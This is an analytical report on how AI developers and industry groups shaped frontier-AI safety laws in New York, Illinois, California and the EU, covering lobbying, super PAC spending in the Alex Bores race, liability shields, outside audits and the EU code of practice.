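Industry groups began by asking Hochul to reject the bill. Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* reported that the Chamber of Progress told her it would be "an eviction notice" for New York's AI start-ups. The bill, however, covered only companies that had spent over $100 million on training. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025) reported that NetChoice and the American Innovators Network also pressed her to reject it. The network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs, signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 in the state in 2025. It also spent more than $100,000 on digital ads against the RAISE Act and other New York bills.

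By December, lobbyists for AI companies were specifically asking Hochul to drop the release ban because they thought it was vague and could stifle innovation, according to WRVO's *Gov. Kathy Hochul wants to soften New York's AI bill* (2025). Julie Samuels, president of the trade group Tech:NYC, said openly that New York should copy California's law. In her signing memo, Hochul made a complaint similar to the lobbyists', that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

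This is good evidence that the industry helped to remove the ban, but unlike Anthropic's letter on SB 1047, it doesn't identify a particular developer. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reports that Alphabet and Meta concentrated their lobbying money on bills like the RAISE Act, but the spending doesn't show what they asked for. Bores had also given the leading AI companies two drafts before he introduced the bill. Some responded in detail, so developers may have won concessions that comparing the published texts wouldn't reveal.

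Hochul may have had her own reasons for using California's text. Two people who had seen her proposal told the journalist Issie Lapowsky that it went further than Tech:NYC had sought in talks with legislators (*New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*). The trade group had preferred some of the RAISE Act's language to SB 53's. Gounardes said that Hochul's office insisted on California's approach and that he could not change its mind. President Trump was also preparing an executive order against state AI laws, which he signed on December 11. Hochul acknowledged that the order factored into her decision, and a law that matched California's would be harder to attack as part of a patchwork of state laws.

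Hochul's fundraising is weaker evidence. Ron Conway, an investor who supported Leading the Future, and Tech:NYC both held fundraisers for her, according to Dayen, the executive editor of *The American Prospect*. But Bores also co-hosted a fundraiser for her, on October 3, that brought in nearly $250,000. One of Lapowsky's sources had a "gut reaction" that the super PAC had scared Hochul. Her spokesperson answered that donations have no impact on government decisions, and nobody has produced a document or a named witness to show otherwise.

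Hochul had proposed California's 15-day deadline and its single $1 million limit on fines, but legislators secured some concessions during the last ten days. According to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), the sponsors won back the 72-hour deadline and a duty to report when a company reasonably believes an incident has happened. They also gained the words "in detail" and an oversight office with broader authority than California's. Bores said this proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety".

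SB 53 helped both sides in these negotiations. It gave Hochul a text that the largest developers already had to follow, so she could sign a safety law that added little to their obligations. It also gave the sponsors a minimum to build on. The final act includes a finding that major developers had voluntarily made safety frameworks an industry best practice, so the act itself describes the practice it codifies.

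Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for the softened law after Hochul signed it. OpenAI's Chris Lehane still preferred a single federal standard but called New York's alignment with California "a big step in the right direction".

### The campaign against Bores

Leading the Future started in August 2025, two months after the RAISE Act passed. It wants light federal regulation that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among its biggest donors, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

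Bores announced in October 2025 that he would run for Congress in New York's 12th District, where Representative Jerrold Nadler was retiring. Leading the Future made him its first prominent target. Its opening ad, which said the RAISE Act would "crush innovation", ran the week Hochul proposed her rewrite, more than six months before the primary. Lapowsky suggests the group may also have wanted to influence Hochul. The timing is consistent with that, but the group could also have advertised early to define a little-known candidate before his rivals did.

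Leading the Future spent about $8 million in total against Bores. Public First, a rival network that campaigns for stronger safeguards, spent about $15 million to support him according to Stan, or about $11 million according to West Side Spirit's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in Crowded Race*. Anthropic donated $20 million to Public First's advocacy group, Public First Action, according to *AI super PACs Alex Bores New York 12th district*, an article published before the vote.

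Bores lost the Democratic primary on June 23, 2026. The Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026) reported that Lasher led him by 39% to 35% with 85% of the vote counted. Leading the Future could claim to have beaten the author of a law it opposed, and its ads may have made the difference in a race this close. But Lasher campaigned on AI safety as well, so the district did not choose an opponent of regulation. He also had the advantage of being Nadler's chosen successor (NOTUS, *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*).

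The attacks also made Bores better known. His popularity surged after the super PAC targeted him, according to *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* (2026). He had not planned to make AI the center of his campaign, but the groups fighting over him made it the center. They spent far more on his race than anyone had spent on ads about the bill.

### The November midterms

The two networks entered the general election with different strategies. The table uses figures from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a syndicated report published when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

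| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending in the 2026 elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates who won | 41 (85%) | 10 (59%) |
| Prominent success | Defeat of Alex Bores | Election of Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel |
| Prominent failure | Darline Graham's loss in South Carolina | Defeat of Alex Bores |

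Leading the Future's higher success rate mostly reflects its choice of races. Stan reports that it spent about $10 million in the general election, largely on safe seats. Backing a candidate who would win anyway may earn a member's gratitude, but it doesn't change who sits in Congress. In South Carolina, where the outcome was less certain, its Republican arm and a closely linked super PAC spent $4.8 million on Senator Graham, who lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024.

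Technology money in general did badly in competitive races. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, combined the cryptocurrency and AI industries' super PACs and found that their side had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. This is weak evidence about AI money alone, since crypto groups supplied much of the total. The losses also may not reflect voters' views of either network's policies. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, and most Republicans lost whether their funders supported or opposed AI regulation.

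Public First had more success with candidates who had written AI laws. Wiener and Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, both won seats in the House. The network had transferred $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Of the three best-known state sponsors in these races, Wiener and Rutinel will sit in the next Congress and Bores will not.

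### Executives' donations and company positions

OpenAI welcomed the version of New York's law that Hochul signed, while its president, Brockman, helped fund a campaign against the law's author. The company and the campaign were much closer on federal policy, where Lehane wanted a national safety standard and Leading the Future wanted national rules that would override state rules. A person could consistently hold both positions, but a legislator who had just seen $8 million of attack ads might not be very reassured by the company's statement welcoming the law.

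Brockman's donations also drew objections from many OpenAI employees after the Bores race, and he backed out of giving another $25 million, the same amount he had given earlier in the year. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, which leaves open whether the donations were appropriate. OpenAI did not immediately respond to questions after the election, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. Conway distanced himself from Leading the Future the same month and said through a spokesperson that he would not donate again.

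Anthropic donated to Public First in its own name, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also funded the group. The company's donation was consistent with its public support for regulation, but its position on the RAISE Act was more flexible than the donation suggests. It supported the law after Hochul had removed the release ban, and its money then helped Bores, who had written the ban. Critics could also ask why one AI company's election spending should be more acceptable than another's, and Bores's opponents could cite Public First in answer to any complaint about Leading the Future.

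Meta also spent corporate money, and its spending matched its public stance. The San Francisco Public Press reports that the company put $65 million into two super PACs that focused mostly on California candidates, and described its aim as countering burdensome AI legislation.

### Effects on the law and on other sponsors

Leading the Future did not exist when the legislature passed the RAISE Act in June, so it can't have influenced that vote. It could have influenced Hochul's rewrite in December, but ordinary lobbying, a California law she could use as a model and the threat from Washington are enough to explain her changes. The evidence that the group affected the text is mainly the timing and one anonymous opinion.

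Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for technology regulation, thinks Leading the Future had a broader goal of intimidating lawmakers into avoiding the subject of AI regulation. Whether this worked is hard to test, because a legislator who decides not to introduce a bill leaves no record, but the visible evidence suggests it did not. Illinois legislators passed a frontier AI law with outside audits, and even some politicians whom the group helped did not adopt its views. For example, it spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who endorsed state AI rules that its donors opposed.

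Voters may have become a greater worry for politicians than super PACs. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and more than half said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice of candidate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The fight over Bores probably helped raise the subject's profile. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) called his primary the country's highest-profile AI fight. But the primary can account for only a small part of the national mood, since local disputes over data centers and a series of AI-enabled hacks reached many more people.

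Campaign money could still be effective in Congress, where blocking a bill takes less support than passing one. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Democrats will have 56. A network that has helped dozens of members win their seats could weaken or stop a bill without majority support.

Nine months after softening the RAISE Act, Governor Hochul was considering stricter rules. She said in September 2026 that the state could require safeguards such as a "kill switch", according to Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. Her statement came two months after the Hugging Face break-in and in the same week that Newsom ordered California's agencies to consider similar measures. In November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce AI laws, and the state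 opened its registration portal for large developers. Hochul also launched a research center at Binghamton University that will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help the new office review companies' safety frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The June bill did not require this outside check.

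## Illinois: a liability shield fails and outside audits pass

Illinois was the first US state to require outside audits of frontier AI developers. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, requires the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year. In April, OpenAI was backing another Illinois bill, SB 3444, which would have protected developers from lawsuits over mass deaths if they published a safety framework. Anthropic opposed that bill, but by mid-May both companies supported SB 315.

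### A liability shield in return for publishing

Senator Bill Cunningham, a Chicago Democrat, filed SB 3444 on February 4. Cutinello (2026), in *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI*, calls it an initiative of OpenAI, and the bill's text also suggests OpenAI's involvement. Developers could qualify for the liability shield by agreeing to follow the EU's code of practice for AI models or by letting a federal agency evaluate their models. In an August 2025 letter, OpenAI (2025) had asked California to accept the same two alternatives.

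The shield covered "critical harm". The bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, defined this as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. A frontier model had to cause or enable the harm, either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or by acting on its own in a way that would be a crime for a person. The developer would not be liable if it met three conditions:

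1. It did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly.
2. It had published a safety protocol and followed it before releasing the model.
3. It had published a summary of its risk assessments when it released the model.

Suppose a developer carelessly omits a standard test that its protocol doesn't mention, then releases a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, and 200 people die. In an ordinary negligence case, the families could win by showing that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Under SB 3444, they would have had to show that it was reckless, which usually means it knew of the danger and ignored it. The shield would have covered only the worst disasters, so a developer could still have been liable for carelessness that hurt 99 people, but not for the same carelessness if it hurt 100.

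The largest developers would have had to do almost nothing new to get this protection. They already had to publish safety frameworks in California, and SB 3444 accepted compliance with another state's similar rules. It also waived the publishing conditions for a new model if the developer foresaw no material difference from one it had already evaluated. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, that the bill set the bar "very low". She said that a company's state of mind typically doesn't matter to liability for highly dangerous activities.

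OpenAI argued that SB 3444 reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. A liability shield can encourage safety, because companies may publish and follow a safety plan to earn it, but SB 3444 offered the same protection for a weak plan as for a strong one. Anthropic's 2024 proposal for California's SB 1047 was nearly the opposite, because a poor plan would have made a developer more likely to be liable after a catastrophe.

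Anthropic publicly opposed SB 3444 in the week of April 17, as Wired first reported. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state government relations, called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Anthropic supported SB 3261, which combined safety plans for frontier models with rules to protect children from chatbots. According to Munis, that bill would have made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

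### OpenAI changes its position

The table sets each company's stance beside the text that legislators were considering at the time.

| Date in 2026 | Text | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | SB 3444, with the liability shield | Supports | Opposes; supports SB 3261 |
| May 13 | SB 315, first version, with audits from 2027 | Supports; disavows the shield the same week | Supports |
| May 21 | SB 315 as amended, with audits from 2028 | Supports | Supports, after requesting some of the changes |

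According to *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026), OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer said in written testimony to the Illinois Senate that the company did "not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's earlier support for the bill, which contained little besides that liability shield. Even publishing a safety protocol was required only as a condition for receiving the shield.

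Legislators never amended SB 3444 or voted on it. On May 22, the Senate sent it back to the committee that assigns bills, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). Five days later, Cunningham became a chief co-sponsor of SB 315.

### How the audits got into SB 315

Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, sponsored both SB 3261 and SB 315. She also filed SB 3312 on February 3, which had the same title as the eventual law and would have required safety frameworks and incident reports. The official summary in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026) does not mention audits.

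On May 11 Edly-Allen filed an amendment that put new text, including annual audits, into SB 315, a business bill that had been idle for a year. "We need to have outside reporting rather than reporting from within," she told Moore (2026), in *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations*. Moore reports that the text came out of private negotiations that included OpenAI and Anthropic. Edly-Allen gave up her child safety bill for the new text because of "recommendations and red lines" that emerged in those talks. It is unclear whose red lines they were, or who proposed the audits.

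Most of SB 315 follows the laws of California and New York. It uses the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in yearly revenue, and the largest developers have the same basic duties to publish a safety framework, follow it and report on their models' risks. They must also give safety staff an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers. The deadlines for reporting incidents (72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger) and the main penalties (up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones) match New York's. Only the attorney general can sue for those penalties.

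The definition of a critical incident is also close to California's, so a developer in Illinois probably wouldn't have to report an event like the Hugging Face break-in either.

The next table compares the May 11 text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), with the version that passed.

| Provision | May 11 | As passed | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of framework and audit duties | 2027 | January 1, 2028 | Looser |
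| Who can be an auditor | Any third party that follows "best practices" | Must show competence and access to technical experts; no financial interest in the developer | Stricter |
| What the auditor can see | Unredacted materials as necessary | All materials reasonably necessary, but the developer may restrict copying and note-taking | Mixed |
| What the auditor must report | Any noncompliance found | "Material deviations" and the reasons for them, plus the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest | Mixed |
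| What state officials can read | The audit report, except for redactions that federal law requires | The developer may also redact trade secrets and security details | Looser |
| Following federal rules instead | Possible for incident reports only | Possible for the whole act, if the federal rules require comparable audits | Mixed |
| Registration | None | Yearly disclosure statement and fees, from 2027 | Stricter |
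| Private lawsuits | Not mentioned | No new right to sue over violations | Clearer |

Schweikert (2026), in *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, reports that the changes came from recommendations and requests by the state's emergency management agency, the nonprofit Secure AI Project, Anthropic and Senate Republicans. One change can be traced to the Republican leader, John Curran, who complained on May 13 that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbor from being an auditor. Six days later Edly-Allen filed an amendment with qualifications for auditors, and Curran eventually became a co-sponsor.

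The other changes are harder to attribute. The agency had an interest in the fees because they pay for its work, but New York's law already contained similar ones. Anthropic and every other large developer would benefit from the limits on what auditors can copy and what the state can read. Schweikert does not say which changes Anthropic requested, so the evidence for its influence is weaker here than for SB 1047.

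Edly-Allen's last two amendments made smaller changes. One removed a sentence that barred cities from regulating AI disclosures in advertising, though the act still lets only the state regulate frontier models. The other deleted a clause under which an outside company that modified a frontier model could count as a frontier developer. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a start-up coalition, had worried about companies that build on other developers' models. Deleting the clause may not protect them, because the definition of a frontier model still counts the computing power used in its original training.

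The clause on private lawsuits is much narrower than OpenAI's shield. Nobody can sue a developer merely for breaking SB 315, but victims keep whatever rights they have under other laws, including the right to sue for negligence.

The Senate passed the amended bill on May 21 by 52 to 5, and the House followed on May 27 by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its most distinctive duty begins a year later.

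### What the auditors will check

The auditor must determine whether a company has substantially complied with the act's rules on safety frameworks, including the duty to follow its own framework. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes this as confirming that companies comply "with their own standards". An auditor could report a violation if a developer skipped a test it had promised to run, but not if the developer had never promised the test, even if the model was dangerous.

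Even this limited check would have helped in the Midas Project's dispute with OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex. An auditor would have had to take a position after seeing internal documents that outsiders could not see. But audits also strengthen the incentive SB 53 gave developers to make vaguer promises.

The audit required by SB 315 resembles the yearly outside review of procedures that Anthropic had already promised in its framework. SB 315 also doesn't ask auditors to judge "reasonable care", which had been one of Anthropic's concerns about SB 1047. The law therefore suits Anthropic's existing practice better than that of most competitors. This is equally consistent with a wish to raise rivals' costs and with support for a practice the company considered useful.

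The fines for avoiding an audit may be too low. If an audit cost $5 million a year, a company would save money by refusing to hire an auditor, because it would pay at most $1 million the first time and $3 million each time after that. As in California, bad publicity would probably deter a large developer more than the fine.

### The objections of TechNet and the start-ups

TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, argued at the April hearing that separate state laws create a patchwork that small companies struggle to follow. Its adviser Jarrett Catlin warned that companies might leave Illinois if it became a "compliance outlier". After Edly-Allen published the new qualifications for auditors, TechNet's Ninia Linero objected that private firms would still have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification.

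Linero's point is reasonable. The act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from financial accounting, where professional bodies have developed such standards over many decades. No comparable standards exist for frontier AI. Two auditors could disagree about whether a departure from a framework is material, and a developer could choose the more lenient auditor. The ban on tying an auditor's pay to its findings does not prevent this, because an auditor that wants to be rehired next year still has a reason to be lenient. However, checking whether a company followed its own written plan requires less judgment than checking whether its models are safe.

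Kudon's main complaint, that audits are an "expensive requirement" for start-ups with few or no lawyers, is weaker because companies with less than $500 million in revenue don't need one. He answered that this threshold will matter less as AI companies grow. That is true, but a company that passes it is no longer a start-up in the usual sense.

He also thought the audits broke an understanding that three states would follow the same framework in the first year of such laws. Lobbyists had encouraged states to copy one another so that companies would face a single standard in practice. NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress also opposed the bill. OpenAI also had an interest in uniform rules but accepted the audits. Its vice president Ann O'Leary described SB 315, along with the California and New York laws, as part of "a de facto nationwide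 approach".

Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton Accountable AI Lab, had the opposite worry. He called the bill a positive development but feared that modest standards like these could become the long-term norm.

### California prepares auditors but does not require audits

California began to supply what Linero found missing in Illinois. In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which establishes independent organizations to assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity (CIO Dive). Neither law requires frontier developers to hire an outside assessor or auditor. SB 813's framework is voluntary and starts on January 1, 2027, according to a press release from its sponsor, state Senator Jerry McNerney.

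Illinois requires audits but has no system for approving auditors, while California is building such a system without requiring anyone to use it. A developer could hire an auditor from California's registry for its Illinois audit, and California's standards might become customary over time. Legislators in either state could then make audits compulsory or stricter without first creating an auditing profession.

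SB 813 became less ambitious before it reached Newsom. An earlier version would have created a California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The commission would have written minimum standards for compliance, more advanced standards for safety, and procedures for suspending auditors. The final law gives this work to the existing Government Operations Agency. Legislators made a similar change to SB 1047 in 2024, after Anthropic had asked for it. The reason for the change to SB 813 is unclear, and the state's budget could explain it as well as industry pressure could.

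OpenAI announced in September that it supported both bills, along with two others on children's chatbots and biological threats, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. California's legislature finishes its regular work by the end of August in even-numbered years, so the announcement came too late to affect the bills' wording. It may have made them easier to sign. But AB 1405 already contained a system for enrolling auditors in April 2025, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) shows, and McNerney traced SB 813 to a main recommendation of Newsom's expert panel.

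### Did the companies lead, follow or bargain?

OpenAI backed the liability shield, but the legislature did not pass it. Because Anthropic opposed the shield, supporters could not present it as something that all leading developers wanted. Anthropic's opposition may not have decided the outcome, though, because experts told Munis in April that the bill was unlikely to pass anyway. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, had called the bill a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time".

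On audits, OpenAI looks more like a follower. A year earlier it had lobbied against SB 53, which did not require audits, and it endorsed SB 315 two days after Edly-Allen filed the text that required them. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* suggests that the company had seen where AI legislation was heading. But a large company rarely reviews and approves a 20-page bill in two days, so OpenAI had probably seen the audit clause during the private negotiations and may have accepted it in return for something else.

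If there was a bargain, each company gave something up. OpenAI lost its liability shield, and Anthropic did not get the child safety provisions it had supported, at least not in this bill. Anthropic also accepted a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, although SB 3261 allowed 15 days and the company had asked for the same period in California in 2024. In return, both got a third state law with the same thresholds and mostly the same duties as the first two. These outcomes are consistent with a bargain but don't prove there was one.

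The rivalry between the companies may have helped legislators pursue stricter rules, though mainly before the votes. In April, Edly-Allen could point to a leading developer that supported stricter rules than OpenAI wanted. After the outrage over SB 3444, opposing a second safety bill would have embarrassed OpenAI, particularly if its main competitor supported the bill. By the time the Senate voted, both companies supported the bill. This undermined the trade groups' warnings, because two of the companies that would have to pay for audits had said they could accept them.

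New York is a rough comparison. An early draft of the RAISE Act required outside audits, but sponsors dropped the requirement before the legislature passed the bill in June 2025. NYU Stern's center attributes the removal to negotiations that industry heavily influenced. In Illinois, where two major developers endorsed the bill, the audit requirement stayed in. But the Illinois legislature also voted a year later, when large developers already faced similar duties in two other states and an audit requirement was the main thing left to add.

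Federal inaction may have mattered more than either company. Illinois lawmakers cited it as their reason for acting, and Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* argues that opponents of regulation brought about state action by blocking federal rules. The Hugging Face break-in cannot explain the audits, since both chambers had voted more than a month before it happened. The House passed the bill with no votes against it, so the outcome did not depend on a few members whom a company might have persuaded. Still, some Republicans might have been less willing to support the bill if OpenAI and Anthropic had opposed it.

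## The European Union: lobbying, the code of practice and the delays

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, powers that no US state has given a regulator. The Commission can test a frontier model itself, order changes, fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, and restrict the model's sale in Europe. Developers lobbied on the Act while legislators were writing it, commented on the code of practice that explains how to comply with it, and in some cases asked for a delay.

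The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its draft sorted AI systems mainly by use. Companies that built systems for "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants, would have to document them and keep a human in charge. The draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models such as GPT-3, which a customer can put to almost any use. Legislators therefore had to decide how much of the burden to place on the model's developer and how much on the customer.

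### What OpenAI asked for in private

In June 2022, three OpenAI employees told Commission officials that the company feared legislators would treat every general-purpose system as high-risk. In September the company sent officials a seven-page white paper. Perrigo (2023) made it public in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* after freedom of information requests.

The version of the AI Act that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023 matched several of OpenAI's requests. It did not presume that general-purpose systems were high-risk, and it gave "foundation models" a separate, shorter list of duties. Legislators also dropped an amendment that would have made generative AI high-risk if people could mistake its output for human work. OpenAI had wanted to exempt minor uses in hiring and education, such as drafting a job description for a person to edit. Parliament's text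 exempted systems that merely assist human decisions, and a version of that exemption is in the final Act.

This is good evidence of industry influence but weaker evidence of OpenAI's influence, because Microsoft and Google had also argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that apply AI to high-risk uses. Meta wanted exemptions for open-source models, according to the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI said European policymakers had asked for its comments.

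In its white paper, OpenAI clearly tried to forestall a high-risk label by describing its voluntary measures, such as a ban on generating images of specific people, and suggesting that they made the label unnecessary. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, told Perrigo that companies boast about such measures but refuse to have them made the legal minimum.

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Congress that a government agency should license the most powerful AI systems. He then toured world capitals calling for global regulation. This contrasts with the white paper, but less than it seems to, because OpenAI wrote the paper eight months before Altman's testimony, when it had not yet released ChatGPT. A company can also consistently want licenses for very powerful models and lighter rules for the products it already sells, though that combination would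 restrict it little in the short term. Altman also had "a lot" of criticisms of the Act that May and said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply, but he soon withdrew the warning.

### The push for self-regulation

Parliament still had to negotiate its text with the member states. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing the text's duties on foundation models with what they called mandatory self-regulation. Developers would follow codes of conduct and publish model cards, with no penalties at first.

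Two European developers, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had lobbied against binding rules for models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued publicly that the law should regulate products rather than the models inside them. Mistral had unusually good access to the French government. Its lobbyist Cédric O was a former minister, and the political scientist Charles Thibout describes close ties between Mensch and President Emmanuel Macron, TechCentral.ie reports. But the governments had their own economic motive, because they wanted European companies to catch up with American ones. Italy signed the paper although it had no developer of similar prominence to protect.

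Negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023 and kept binding duties. The table shows how the rules for general-purpose models changed.

| Text | What developers of general-purpose models had to do |
|---|---|
| Commission's proposal, April 2021 | Nothing specific |
| Parliament's version, June 2023 | Assess risks, prevent illegal content and disclose the use of copyrighted training data |
| French, German and Italian paper, November 2023 | Follow codes of conduct and publish model cards, with no penalties at first |
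| Final Act, 2024 | All models: technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training content. Most powerful models: also evaluate the model, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft |

Parliament's version of the Act required developers to assess the risks of every foundation model. The final Act requires this only for models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. That threshold is a tenth of the one in the US state laws, so the European rules also cover models trained with less computation. Open-source models are exempt from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk.

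The Act imposed legal requirements rather than the self-regulation the three governments had wanted, but it left much of the detail to a voluntary code backed by penalties. Mistral's partnership with Microsoft, announced in February 2024, damaged its reputation as an independent European alternative. Some members of Parliament complained that concessions they had made to help a European company had ended up helping an American one.

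### How typical these companies were

A study of an earlier stage suggests that most businesses were less hostile to regulation than this lobbying implies. In *AI regulation in the European Union*, Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2024) analyzed answers to a public consultation that the Commission held in 2020, a year before it proposed the Act. They excluded private citizens, unidentified respondents and organizations outside the EU, which left 505 of the 1,216 submissions. Businesses and their associations sent 201 of the 505.

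Respondents rated six worries about AI, such as discrimination and danger to safety, from 1 (not important) to 5 (very important). They rated six possible legal requirements, including human oversight, record-keeping and clear liability rules, on the same scale. The table gives the average scores predicted by the researchers' statistical model.

| Group | Concern about AI | Support for legal requirements |
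|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic institutions | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| Nongovernmental organizations | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, including trade unions | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses wanted looser rules than everyone else, but on average they still rated the requirements as important. Technology companies' average rating was 4.06 and other businesses' was 4.22, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap between businesses and other groups was wider in countries with stronger AI industries. Businesses in the country with the weakest commercial AI sector would rate legal requirements at about 4.4, and those in the country with the strongest at about 4.1.

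A company can easily agree in a questionnaire that human oversight is important and later ask for an exemption from the clause that would require it. The consultation took place before general-purpose models were a political issue, so it provides little evidence about the dispute of 2023. Tallberg and colleagues measured what organizations wanted, but not whether they got it.

### A code that makes compliance easier to prove

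The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them but does not specify which tests are good enough. Independent experts wrote a code of practice to fill such gaps, and the Commission published it on July 10, 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all general-purpose models. The chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk and requires their developers to write and follow a safety framework, as most leading developers already did.

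If two developers run the same tests on similar models but only one has signed the code, the signatory can show the Commission that it followed the code's safety chapter. The other has to persuade officials that its own method satisfies the Act, and the Commission has warned that such companies may receive more requests for information. The Commission must also consider commitments under the code when it sets a fine.

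The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. Nearly a thousand people and organizations took part, but developers also had their own workshops with the experts. Google and Meta criticized the drafts in February 2025. The next draft dropped most of the numerical targets for measuring compliance. It also moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the risks developers had to assess to a list of risks they could consider.

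These changes helped the companies, and the timing suggests that their criticism had an effect. The timing is weaker evidence than Anthropic's itemized letter on SB 1047, because many others were commenting at the same time and the US government was attacking European technology rules. The developers also lost on an important point. The final code requires them to have outside evaluators test any model with systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. California's SB 53 has no such requirement, and the outside audits in Illinois check whether a company followed its plan rather than testing the model itself.

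Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, saying it supported AI safety but considered the copyright provisions an overreach and other parts harmful to innovation. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

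Kaplan's second objection could matter in court, because a voluntary code cannot add to the duties in a law. But Meta still has to obey the Act. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that releasing a model openly does not change this if the model poses systemic risk. Models released before August 2, 2025, including Meta's, have until August 2027 to comply.

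### Has refusing to sign cost anything?

The Commission could begin enforcing these rules on August 2, 2026. Three weeks later its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, sent the first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two groups of recipients. The first group, developers of some of the most advanced models, had to answer questions about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. The second was more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. They had to explain how they were complying with the copyright and transparency rules.

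So the AI Office chose the larger group for failing to publish something the Act requires and for staying out of the talks, not for refusing to sign the code. A company that declined to sign but published what the Act requires and joined the talks would have avoided that set of questions. The Commission has not published the list of recipients, so Meta or xAI may have received either kind of request.

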